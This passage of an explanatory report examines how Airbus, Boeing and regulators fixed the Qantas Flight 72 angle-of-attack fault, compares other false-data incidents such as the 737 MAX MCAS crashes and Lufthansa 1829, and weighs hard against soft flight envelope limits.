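| 2 min 56 s | Crew switches the captain's air data to the third unit |
| 3 min 33 s | Crew switches the captain's attitude and heading to the third unit |
| 56 min 53 s | Aircraft lands back at Perth |

The crew saw a series of caution messages, including the inertial fault. They pressed both buttons and both "OFF" lights came on, but messages kept scrolling across the screen. The inertial part kept sending data until after landing. Almost all of these data carried an invalid flag, so other systems could ignore them. The recorders show no stall or overspeed warnings, and the flight controls behaved normally throughout.

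The evidence that the procedure prevented another dive is weak. In the 28 seconds before the crew switched off the air data part of the unit, the recorder captured two altitude spikes, two air temperature spikes and four small jumps in airspeed, all flagged as valid, but no spikes in the angle of attack. The unit may not have been sending false angles, or the recorder, which took one sample a second, may have missed them. On Flight 72, about 4% of the angle of attack samples in the first 12 minutes were false. At that rate, a run of 28 samples would contain no false angle about one time in three.

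A dive would have been unlikely in those 28 seconds anyway. At the rate estimated earlier for Flight 72, two or three badly timed pairs of spikes in 12 minutes, the chance was roughly one in ten. These estimates are rough and are not the ATSB's. The procedure may have helped more during the remaining 56 minutes of the flight, but no one can say whether the aircraft would have dived without it. In September 2006, the faulty unit's air data part stayed on for half an hour without causing a dive.

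On Flight 71, a prepared crew switched off the right part in under half a minute, with only the inertial fault message to go on, and this stopped the false air data. On Flight 72, the first dive began two minutes after the first false data. A crew acting as fast would have removed the faulty unit's angle-of-attack data about a minute and a half before the dive.

After the December flight, Airbus searched its database of aircraft fault reports for the unusual combination of GPS and probe-heating faults seen on all three flights. Reports were available for 248 of the 397 A330s and A340s with this ADIRU model. Airbus found the three known flights and one other case, on a Jetstar A330 in February 2008, which investigators traced to an unrelated hardware fault. It found no such cases on A330s and A340s with another ADIRU model, or on its smaller airliners with the same model. This is fairly good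 evidence that the fault was rare, although reports were missing for over a third of the aircraft most likely to have had it.

### A new angle-of-attack algorithm

Switching off a unit protected only that flight, and only if the crew acted quickly enough. The permanent fix was new software for the flight control primary computers. Airbus first released an interim version that changed how the computers checked and filtered five quantities, including the angle of attack. Qantas had installed it on all its A330s by November 2009, 13 months after the accident.

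The new algorithm still uses the average of sensors 1 and 2, not the median. But it has no 1.2-second memorisation period, and so no unchecked sample at the end of one. The ATSB describes two other changes:

- The computers make additional checks that the three angles agree with one another.
- The computers also watch each angle over time for inconsistency or oscillation. If they find a problem, they reject that unit's air data part for the rest of the flight.

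The second change addresses the old algorithm's failure to count past spikes. Rejecting the unit for this reason also stops its data from setting off false stall warnings, so a crew would have fewer distractions. The ATSB's account omits how many spikes the computers tolerate and which angle they use in the moments after a deviation, so an outsider cannot check whether some other pattern could still get through.

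Airbus also reviewed how the primary computers handle every other quantity from the ADIRUs. Engineers considered how large, long and frequent spikes would have to be to affect the flight path, and looked at other patterns of false data. As a result, they changed the algorithms for several quantities. Airbus extended the review to the flight control computers of the A320 and A380 and revised its internal guide for system designers. The ATSB thought this kind of examination could probably have found the original flaw, although engineers now knew what to look for.

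The rest of the world's fleet took longer. EASA certified the final software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models during 2011, and made it compulsory for most of them that October. EASA (2012) revised that directive the following February. EASA's main stated reason was a different hazard, in which the autopilot could re-engage on false airspeeds and command an abrupt change of pitch. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2013) quotes a later EASA directive that calls the software a "final fix solution" for the Flight 72 problem as well. The FAA gave US operators ten months, until about October 2014, to install the software, and estimated the cost at five hours' work, or $425, for each of 59 aircraft.

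Installing the software ended the requirement for the crew procedure, which the later EASA directive describes as an interim solution.

### A stricter self-test

The ATSB considered whether Airbus should redesign the ECAM, which had overwhelmed Flight 72's crew with messages. It decided that this would be a major undertaking to address one unusual fault, and that letting crews silence messages could hide important ones. It thought the more serious problem was that the air data fault message, the one that would have helped, came so late. Improving the ADIRU's own fault detection was therefore the better solution.

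Northrop Grumman first tried a direct approach. It tested ways for the unit to compare the labels and values it meant to send with the ones it actually sent, which is a check on the very step that probably failed. These checks slowed the unit's most frequent tasks too much. At Airbus's request, the company instead tightened the existing wraparound test of a dummy word:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
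| Failures in a row needed | Three | Two |
| Outputs that must fail before the unit reports a serious fault | All those of the air data or inertial part | Two of that part |
| What the unit does then | Sends a fault message | Sends a fault message, has the healthy part report the fault too, and stops all transmissions from the failed part |

The change in the last row matters most, because a unit that stops sending data is much safer than one that keeps sending false values. But the test still uses only a dummy word. The old version probably detected a brief problem on Flight 72, and the ATSB does not say whether the new limits would have shut the unit down. The modified test had passed its trials by October 2011, and the company expected certification by the end of that year.

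Northrop Grumman never found the exact mechanism, so it could not remove the cause. It was still considering ways to make the processor module more robust in November 2010. It added a function that records when the unit's fault monitoring shuts down. Qantas and Jetstar changed the wiring and software on their A330s to record more of the first unit's data, so investigators should have more evidence after another failure.

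### What each repair covers

The new algorithm, the stricter self-test and the crew procedure act at different points between the sensor and the elevator, and each depends on something different going right:

| Failure | New algorithm | Stricter self-test | Crew procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit sends repeated spikes and an inertial fault message appears, as on Flight 72 | Rejects the unit | May silence the unit, if the dummy word also fails | Stops the false data once the crew acts |
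| One unit sends repeated spikes but its inertial part seems healthy | Rejects the unit | May silence the unit, if the dummy word also fails | No message prompts the crew |
| Two vanes stick at similar wrong angles | May reject the correct sensor | Does not test for this | No message prompts the crew |

The redesigned algorithm protects the most aircraft because it works regardless of which company made the unit or why the data are false. The crew procedure applied only to aircraft with the Northrop Grumman model, fewer than half of the A330s and A340s, although all of them had the flawed algorithm. The procedure also took time to carry out, and in principle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could force a dive almost as soon as a unit failed, before any crew could respond.

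The crew procedure had one advantage over the other two, since the crew did not have to know what the false data looked like. Switching off the air data part stops any false data it might be sending, including errors that no engineer has foreseen. A filter and a self-test catch only the faults their designers thought of, or similar ones.

A jammed vane sends a steady, believable angle, which the ADIRU passes on correctly. If two vanes stick at about the same angle, they outvote the one that is right. From July 2015, EASA required another version of the A330 and A340 software, partly to detect such blockages, as its *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0124R3* (2017) explains. EASA (2019) warned that even with this software, a blockage could still lead to "undue activation of the Alpha protection", the angle-of-attack protection. The FAA ordered a further upgrade for A330s after reports of blockages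 that the upgraded computers had not detected, according to the US Department of Transportation.

If false data still causes a dive despite all of these defences, the main protection left is a fastened seat belt, and little changed in this area. Australia's aviation regulator and the ATSB reminded passengers to keep their belts on. Three years after the accident, Qantas was still studying whether it could measure how many passengers wore them.

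### Rules on particle strikes

The ATSB could not establish whether a particle from space had triggered the failure, but it still treated such single event effects as a safety issue. When the ADIRU was designed, there were no specific certification requirements for them and no formal guidance for designers. The ATSB rated the issue minor, so it made no formal recommendation. It advised designers to consider the risk and build in protection, especially in systems that strongly affect safety.

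By then the industry had begun to act. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, published a technical specification on the subject in 2006, and Airbus included it in its requirements for equipment makers from 2007. EASA told the ATSB in 2010 that it had asked for an assessment of these effects in recent certifications, including those of the A380 and A350. Daniels, who worked on the A380's landing gear software, says EASA required his team's software to protect against upsets. The software therefore kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, and restored any copy that a particle had changed.

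The ATSB's *Single event effect general risk to avionics* cites the 2006 specification and changes then proposed by the FAA and EASA as evidence of growing awareness. Most of what followed has been guidance. EASA issued an information bulletin in 2012 and revised it in 2021 as *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation*. EASA says manufacturers should make sure the effects on the aircraft are acceptable, and asks for reports of suspected cases. It also warns that if a later test does not reproduce the malfunction, maintenance staff may record "no fault found" and return the equipment to use, as happened with Flight 72's unit in 2006.

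The bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory, and EASA did not consider the hazard an unsafe condition requiring a directive. The bulletin refers manufacturers to a 2018 certification memorandum for the design process. An earlier EASA memorandum, *Development Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware*, states that such memoranda create no legal obligation. Daniels lists a 2016 FAA technical report on ways to limit single event effects. The standards group EUROCAE worked with SAE International on *Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis*, a report on including these effects in safety assessments.

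Manufacturers must still meet the general limits on how often dangerous failures may occur, whether a particle or anything else causes them. Regulators can also act on a particular design. In November 2025, after the JetBlue pitch-down, EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives on the A320 family's flight control software.

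## In what other cases have false data triggered or disabled a protection?

Airbus designed its fixes after Flight 72 mainly for one air data unit sending brief false values. Other crews have faced an accelerometer that came back into use after failing, vanes frozen in place, a wrongly calibrated vane and, probably, corrupted data inside a flight control computer. Each outcome depended on which data were false, how the system compared its sources, how much control the function using the data had, and how the crew could respond.

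### An accelerometer that had failed four years earlier

On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing on autopilot from Perth towards Kuala Lumpur. *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (ATSB, 2007) reports that the crew saw a low-airspeed advisory as they passed 38,000 feet. The airspeed display then showed the aircraft close to its overspeed and stall limits at the same time. Sullivan noticed the same contradiction on Qantas Flight 72 three years later, also off Western Australia.

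The nose rose and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 knots to 158. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near, went off. According to a summary on a pilots' forum, *Malaysia Airlines 777 Perth?*, the captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle then commanded more thrust, and the captain pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The aircraft pitched up again and climbed another 2,000 feet. The crew tried both autopilots, could not use either, and returned to Perth.

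The A330 has three ADIRUs, but the 777 has one main unit with redundancy built into it, plus a separate backup unit. The main unit contains six accelerometers set at different angles, so the software can still work out the aircraft's motion after losing some of them. According to Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment*, accelerometer 5 failed in June 2001 and the software stopped using it. Enough working accelerometers remained that the unit raised no message, and the airline kept flying with it. On the day of the upset, accelerometer 6 also failed. The software excluded it but resumed using number 5 because of a flaw in the algorithm.

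The ATSB found that data from "a known faulty accelerometer" reached the primary flight computer, the autopilot and other systems. The flaw that let the data through dated from the unit's original software. According to Defense Daily, the designers had expected a failed accelerometer's output to drop to zero, but number 5 sent high, erratic values. Airbus's engineers had similarly failed to anticipate repeated spikes, and testing didn't expose either oversight.

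The autopilot and flight control computers, rather than an envelope protection, made the 777 climb. They were responding to a false acceleration, and their normal authority let them take the aircraft close to a stall. Boeing's limits are soft, so the captain could always push the nose down. But the ATSB found that the crew had no specific guidance for such an event, and disconnecting the autopilot removed only one of the systems using the bad data, which is probably why the nose rose a second time. Defense Daily considers it lucky that the backup unit was working, because the upset could otherwise have been worse. The FAA soon ordered operators to replace the faulty unit's software, in an emergency directive that RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control* reproduces in part.

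### Two frozen vanes and a stall

Comparing three sensors fails when two are wrong by the same amount. The earlier estimate of how rarely that would happen assumed that the two fail independently, but vanes on one aircraft share the same weather and maintenance. Twice in six years, two vanes froze together on an A320-family aircraft.

On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after Flight 72, the crew of XL Airways Germany Flight 888T were running functional checks near Perpignan, France, on a leased A320 that the airline was due to return to Air New Zealand. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had earlier rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got inside and froze during the flight, and sensors 1 and 2 stuck at almost the same angle. Sensor 3 still worked, but its readings now disagreed with the other two.

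One of the checks was to slow the aircraft until the angle-of-attack protection activated. The crew decided to do this during the approach, at only about 4,000 feet and without calling out the minimum speeds listed in their programme. As the aircraft slowed, the real angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors kept reporting an angle typical of faster flight, so the protection never activated. *Blokkering av AOA sensors* (2018), a post on the Norwegian aviation blog Grams luftfartsblogg, gives a fall in speed from 136 knots to 99. Autotrim had meanwhile tilted the tailplane to its nose-up stop.

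The stall warning did sound. The BEA, the French investigation agency, took this as a sign that one sensor was still working, which suggests that the warning needed only one high reading, whereas the protection used the two that agreed. The crew applied full thrust, which pushes the nose up on an aircraft with engines under its wings, and the tailplane was pushing it up as well. The flight controls had dropped to direct law, where autotrim stops, and nobody turned the trim wheel. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea about a minute after the warning, killing all seven people on board.

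The BEA's statement of cause, which joeyb747 copied to a forum in *Air New Zealand A320 impacted Mediterranean Sea near Perpignan, 2008*, includes both the improvised demonstration and the blocked sensors. The crew did not know about the blockage, but they had correct airspeeds and would have survived if they had stopped at the published minimum speed. A missed activation is hard to guard against because a protection that has stopped working looks exactly like one that has not yet had to act.

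### The same fault with the opposite effect

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 passengers, took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain. According to the recorder data in Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, angle-of-attack sensor 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after departure, and sensor 2 stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later. The computers rejected sensor 3, the only one still working correctly, because it differed too much from the other two.

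A low reading that never changed kept the protection from acting on Flight 888T, but a similar reading triggered it on Flight 1829. The threshold falls as the Mach number rises, and an A321 gains Mach number as it climbs, so a steady reading of about 4.5 degrees that is harmless at low speed eventually exceeds the threshold during the climb. The captain had a visible clue several minutes after the sensors froze, when the band on the airspeed scale that marks where the protection begins started to grow.

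Shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the co-pilot noticed the odd speed scale and disengaged the autopilot, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency. The aircraft began to descend and lost about 4,000 feet.

The protection normally stops pushing the nose down once the measured angle of attack has fallen enough. On Flight 1829 the vanes were frozen, so the measured angle could not fall however far the nose dropped. Descending also tends to increase the Mach number, which lowers the threshold further and strengthens the nose-down command. The protection would have continued indefinitely, whereas on Flight 72 it stopped within about three seconds.

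Accounts differ on how much the pilots could do with the sidestick. The BFU reported that the crew regained control after about a minute. *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)*, a forum post about EASA's response, describes the dive continuing even with the stick fully back. The protection's design may explain the difference. While it is active, the stick sets the angle of attack, from the threshold when centred to a somewhat higher maximum when fully back. Pulling hard can therefore hold the nose up as long as the frozen reading is below the maximum. But the maximum falls as Mach number rises, and once it drops below the frozen reading, even full back stick commands the nose down. EASA treated this as the worst case.

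The crew ended the problem by forcing the aircraft out of normal law. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that they switched off two of the three air data units. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* mentions only the second, because the computers had already discarded the third. In both accounts, two units were out of use and the system changed to alternate law, which ended the protection.

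EASA based an emergency procedure on this, telling crews to keep one air data part on and switch off the other two. Unlike the bulletin Airbus issued after Flight 72, the procedure did not require crews to know which source was wrong. They lost a protection and two sources of air data, but the procedure was quick and would work whichever vanes had frozen. The BFU wanted to estimate how likely a repeat was, but said the algorithms and their boundary conditions "are not entirely known to the BFU", so it could not fully check the logic that had caused the incident.

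### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) mentions the long worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false angle-of-attack data from a single sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

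Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. At high angles of attack the engine housings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tends to raise the nose. A pilot pulling towards a stall would feel the control column get lighter, but certification rules require the force needed to keep increasing as the stall approaches. MCAS corrected this by tilting the stabiliser (the movable tailplane) nose-down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilot was flying by hand.

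MCAS differed from an envelope protection in several ways. Boeing meant it to change how the controls felt, and it set no limit on the angle of attack, so a pilot could still stall a MAX with MCAS working properly. It moved the stabiliser, which is slower than the elevators but more powerful and stays in position when the command ends. The 737 also has conventional controls, with the column mechanically connected to the hydraulics. The pilots could stop MCAS and reverse its movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or cut power to the trim motor with two switches between the seats.

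Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back against a runaway stabiliser interrupts the trim motor, but Boeing bypassed this for MCAS because a pilot would naturally be pulling back when it was supposed to act.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened after the crashes, thought MCAS might count as a stall protection system, depending on how the aircraft behaved near a stall without it. That matters because stall protection systems must meet specific certification requirements. On the two flights that crashed, MCAS acted much like the A330's functions, lowering the nose without a pilot's command in response to a measured angle of attack.

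The MAX has an angle-of-attack vane on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only the one that fed the flight control computer active on that flight and did not compare the two. Each activation could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, and another could begin five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. Boeing had originally planned a limit of 0.6 degrees but raised it during development so that MCAS would also work at lower speeds.

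The left vane on Lion Air's aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. The captain's stick shaker ran from take-off, and MCAS began to act once the crew had retracted the flaps. The captain trimmed against it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. A different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before, but they cut the power to the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta. An alert that the two vanes disagreed would have helped both crews, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft because the software linked it to an optional display.

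The Ethiopian aircraft's left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one read about 15. By then Boeing had told pilots to use the cutout switches, and the crew did so. But the aircraft was flying fast and already out of trim, and at high speed the air loads on the tail can make the trim wheel extremely hard to turn by hand. The recorder shows that electric trim later came back on. MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

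In principle, then, these crews had more power over MCAS than Sullivan had over the A330's protections, but they lacked the time to recognise the problem among the other warnings. In a September 2019 report, the NTSB found that Boeing had checked its assumptions about pilots by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a false angle of attack also produces. Airbus's simulations of a false activation at low height, run after Flight 72, had a similar weakness.

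The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with new software. Its directive required three main changes to MCAS:

- The software compares the two vanes. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- The total stabiliser movement is small enough for the pilot to hold the aircraft with the column alone.

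Each flight control computer also checks the other's stabiliser commands, and the alert for disagreeing vanes now works on every aircraft.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the redesigned MCAS switches itself off when they do. This avoids a false activation but may keep MCAS from activating when it should. The FAA could accept that risk because it found that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS. Two vanes frozen at similar angles, as on Flight 1829, would still pass the comparison. The limits on how often MCAS can activate and how much authority it has matter most in that case, because they work even when the software hasn't detected the bad data.

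### The A320 order of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The data probably went wrong inside a computer rather than in a sensor. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The second normally moves the elevators, and the first can take over.

AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's report to the FAA. The crew got a fault message for the pitch function of ELAC 2, and the aircraft pitched down without a command while the autopilot stayed engaged. The autopilot corrected the flight path, and the crew diverted to Tampa. JetBlue used the recorder data to trace the event to that computer and replaced it.

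Four weeks later, Airbus told operators in its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) to replace the computer's recent software, version L104, with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, a job of about three hours. Older versions were not affected. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the replacement compulsory without the usual consultation. It allowed an unmodified aircraft to make up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

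EASA warned that the problem was urgent because, in the worst case, an elevator movement could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. On Flight 72, the design limited the two nose-down functions to 10 degrees of elevator. Movements caused by corrupted data inside the computer that controls the elevators are not necessarily limited in this way.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, of which only about 550 might need the repair, at $255 each. Airbus soon said that fewer than 100 of roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed work, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

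Version L104 was a safety improvement, as was the algorithm that introduced the flaw behind Flight 72. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as meant to protect against loss of control in flight. Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it under "Enhanced flight envelope protection availability", as part of a programme to bring the A320 and A330 closer to the newer A350. Under the same heading, Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) presents a limit on pitch in alternate law, which delays a stall if the pilot keeps pulling back. The shared heading suggests, but does not prove, that L104 included this limit. The limit would fill a gap that mattered on Air France 447, whose crew stalled the aircraft after the protections had gone. L104 is missing from the contents of Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026).

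Official investigators have been more cautious about the cause than Airbus, which pointed to solar radiation. The NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026, reproduced by NTSB Reports, does not mention radiation. It cites Airbus's preliminary assessment, which identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". According to the report, Thales, which makes the computers, examined both ELACs in France with NTSB investigators present, and other manufacturers received further components for testing. The latest official document, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July 2026, still calls the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor. It replaces the emergency order, keeps the ban on L104, accepts other ELAC versions besides L103+, and requires changes to the flight manual.

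Responsibility for the software is also in dispute. Thales told Reuters, as Al Jazeera reports, that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that the function in question depended on software Thales was not responsible for. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the French notice of the event mentioned a switchover between computers but not solar radiation. Both explanations could be true, because a corrupted value could have caused the fault that led to the switchover.

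Radiation alone would be an incomplete explanation anyway. SIDC cites an estimate that at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, after the JetBlue flight, aircraft memory could have about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a computer with, for example, one megabyte of unprotected memory would have an error about every 17 hours. Across thousands of aircraft, that is many errors a day, and nearly all of them go unnoticed. Daniels likewise suspects that such errors are common at cruising height and that most designs tolerate them. If so, the main question is why L104 did not.

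### Flight 72 beside the other cases

These cases cannot show how often comparing sensors works, because investigators hear mainly about the failures. What can be compared is how each failure unfolded:

| Flight | What was false | How the system compared sources | What the function could do | What the crew could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 124 (777, 2005) | Acceleration, from an accelerometer that had failed in 2001 | Checked six accelerometers in one unit, but let the failed one back in | Raise the nose until speed fell to 158 knots | Disconnect the autopilot, hold the thrust levers back and fly by hand |
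| Qantas 72 (A330, October 2008) | Brief spikes in angle of attack from one of three units | Averaged two sensors after checking all three, except for one unchecked sample | Up to 10° of nose-down elevator; no sidestick control for about 2 to 3 seconds at a time | Nothing during the dives; afterwards, switch off the faulty air data part, if they could identify it |
| XL Airways Germany 888T (A320, November 2008) | Two vanes frozen at about the same angle | The two frozen vanes outvoted the correct third | Nothing, because the protection did not act | Stop at the published minimum speed; after the stall, trim by hand |
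| Lufthansa 1829 (A321, 2014) | Two vanes frozen at 4.2° and 4.6° | The two frozen vanes outvoted the correct third | Lower the nose for as long as the reading stayed above the threshold; 4,000 feet lost | Pull back, with limited effect, then switch off air data parts to reach alternate law |
| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 (737 MAX, 2018 and 2019) | One vane reading far too high | No comparison | Up to 2.5° of nose-down stabiliser each time, repeatedly | Trim against it, or cut power to the trim motor |
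| JetBlue 1230 (A320, 2025) | Probably data inside a flight control computer | Not established | About 100 feet lost; EASA's worst case is structural failure | Nothing needed, because the autopilot corrected the dive |

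## Should pilots be able to overrule a protection?

The crew of Lufthansa 1829 had to switch off air data units to stop a false protection, while the captain of Malaysia Airlines 124 could push the nose down by hand. Their options differed because Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether the software or the pilot should have final authority at the edge of the flight envelope.

### Limits that stop and limits that resist

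Aviation Today (1999) describes the Airbus design as a "bubble of protection". If an A320 pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, the computers hold the load to 2.5 g, the design limit, even though the structure has a 50% margin beyond that. Rogers lists the A330's other limits in normal law, including 67 degrees of bank, 30 degrees nose up and 15 degrees nose down.

Bartley (2001) of Boeing, in *Boeing B-777*, distinguishes envelope protection, which deters a pilot from exceeding a limit, from envelope limiting, which prevents it. The 777 has only the first kind. In a steep bank, for example, a motor makes the control wheel heavier to turn, but the pilot can overpower it. Rogers adds that a guarded switch on the 777's overhead panel turns off the primary flight computers, which leaves the controls working directly. The Airbus design has no such switch.

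Hardware may explain part of the difference. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the flight research company Calspan that suggested rising resistance works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance. Airbus had chosen a small sidestick, so it may have had little choice but to use hard limits.

### The case for hard limits

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In an emergency, a startled pilot may need the aircraft's full performance at once and can't judge exactly where the limit lies.
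2. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull fully back and get close to that performance without stalling or overstressing the aircraft.
3. Pilots exceed limits by mistake far more often than they need to exceed them.
4. So the software should enforce the limits, even against the pilot.

Airbus (2023) tells crews to rely on the protection by applying full back stick "without any limitation" if they suddenly need the best manoeuvrability, for instance after a ground proximity warning.

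Rogers and three other pilots compared the two designs in flight for the 1999 union paper. All four flew a 777-300 in Seattle, and three of them flew an A330-200 in Toulouse. In each aircraft they descended at 1,500 feet per minute, then pulled up as if to avoid high ground. They pulled at about the standard rate on some runs and much harder on others. In the A330, the harder pulls meant full back stick.

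| Aircraft and condition | Pull-up rate | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing configuration, 145 knots | 3.2° per second | 75 ft | 7.8 s |
| | 6.0° per second (full back stick) | 35 ft | 5.3 s |
| 777, landing configuration, 150 knots | 4.0° per second | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| | 7.6° per second | 67 ft | 4.8 s |
| A330, flaps and gear up, 250 knots | 3.2° per second | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
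| | 5.5° per second (full back stick) | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
| 777, flaps and gear up, 300 knots | 3.5° per second | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| | 6.0° per second | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

Elsewhere, the paper lists the A330's landing-configuration losses as 82 and 52 feet, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. Neither aircraft had a clear advantage overall, but the pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the A330. On one 777 run, the pilot pulled up to 30 degrees, and the aircraft climbed 900 feet before it stopped gaining height, at 105 knots with full thrust.

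The pilots flew only a few runs in this test, the 777 was about 25% heavier than the A330, and all three pilots who flew the A330 already held A320 ratings. The team still preferred soft limits, a judgement it described as subjective, because designers might fail to foresee a situation in which the pilot needs the aircraft's full capability.

The paper also found that no US airline was following Airbus's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. United Airlines changed its procedure after the tests. A hard limit helps in an emergency only if pilots trust it enough to pull the stick fully back.

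### What the accident rates show

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* credits envelope protection with 90% fewer loss-of-control events in the fourth generation of airliners than in the third. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) gives a similar figure of 89% and lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such protection. Both Boeings have soft limits, so the figures support envelope protection but do not favour hard limits over soft ones.

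Airbus describes envelope protection as the third barrier against loss of control, after the autopilot and an alert crew. Newer aircraft have better autopilots and displays, and airlines have improved upset recovery training, so the first two barriers have probably become stronger.

Successful activations rarely attract attention. Australian Aviation's *ATSB closes the book on Jetstar turbulence event* (2026) reports one from August 2026, when turbulence pitched up the nose of a Jetstar A321neo approaching Sydney. ATSB investigators found that the envelope protection had functioned as designed and that the crew had responded appropriately. No one knows whether the crew could have recovered as well without the protection, so such cases are hard to count as accidents avoided.

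### The case for soft limits

Supporters of soft limits reason differently:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and the software or its data may be wrong.
2. In those cases the pilot may understand the situation better than the software.
3. Warnings and heavier controls are enough to keep most pilots from exceeding a limit by mistake.
4. The captain is legally responsible for the flight.
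5. So the pilot should be able to exceed the limits deliberately.

Rogers gives examples of designers failing to foresee a situation. In 1993 an A320 landing in Warsaw aquaplaned on a wet runway. Its software did not allow reverse thrust until there was enough weight on both main wheels, so the crew lost time and ran out of runway. This rule was not an envelope protection, but it also overruled the pilots in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The F-16 fighter originally had hard limits, which kept pilots from commanding enough control movement to recover from a kind of deep stall its designers had not predicted. Pilots who got into it had to eject. The aircraft later received a manual override.

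China Airlines Flight 006 is the case most often cited to show that pilots may need to pull more g than a protection would allow. On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one engine lost power. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the captain was preoccupied with the engine and did not monitor the flight instruments properly. The aircraft rolled over and dived, and the crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. The recovery put about 5 g on the aircraft, twice its design limit, and damaged the tail, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco.

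That the crew used 5 g does not show that they needed it. For an aircraft pulling out of a vertical dive at constant speed V and load factor n, the height lost is:

height lost = (V² / g) × ln(n / (n − 1))

At 400 knots this gives about 3,200 feet at 5 g and 7,200 feet at 2.5 g. At 500 knots the gentler pull-out needs about 6,400 feet more than the harder one. At either speed, the extra height is less than the 9,500 feet the crew had left. This is an illustrative calculation, not the NTSB's, and an aircraft that gained speed during the longer pull-out would need more room. It suggests the crew might have survived with a 2.5 g limit, but by a much smaller margin. The harder pull would matter more at low altitude. Rogers describes a simulated upset in a Boeing 727 where the pilots pulled 3.5 to 4 g and still recovered less than 5,000 feet above the ground.

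Airbus replied that an A320 would not have entered the dive, because its protections would have kept it level. That is a good answer for this accident, which began with the failure of one engine, but a weaker one for an upset that begins after several failures have already removed the protections.

### The landing on the Hudson

US Airways Flight 1549 is better evidence for hard limits. On 15 January 2009 an A320 lost almost all thrust after hitting a flock of geese, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit early, and its electricity kept the aircraft in normal law with its protections working.

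The NTSB found that in the last 150 feet the aircraft was slow enough to activate angle-of-attack protection. The protection let Sullenberger pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, at a height where a stall could have killed many people on board.

The NTSB also found that the protection software damped his nose-up inputs close to the water, which kept the aircraft from reaching the highest angle of attack normally available in that law. The nose therefore rose less than he commanded, and the aircraft hit the water hard. But the NTSB attributed much of the difficulty to the aircraft's low speed on the approach and concluded that the aircraft had performed as well as it could at that moment.

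Sullenberger's accident supports the claim that a pilot under great pressure can safely pull fully back. It can't show whether he would have done worse in an aircraft with soft limits, where he would have had to judge the last few degrees of angle of attack himself, guided by the stick shaker.

### What pilots prefer

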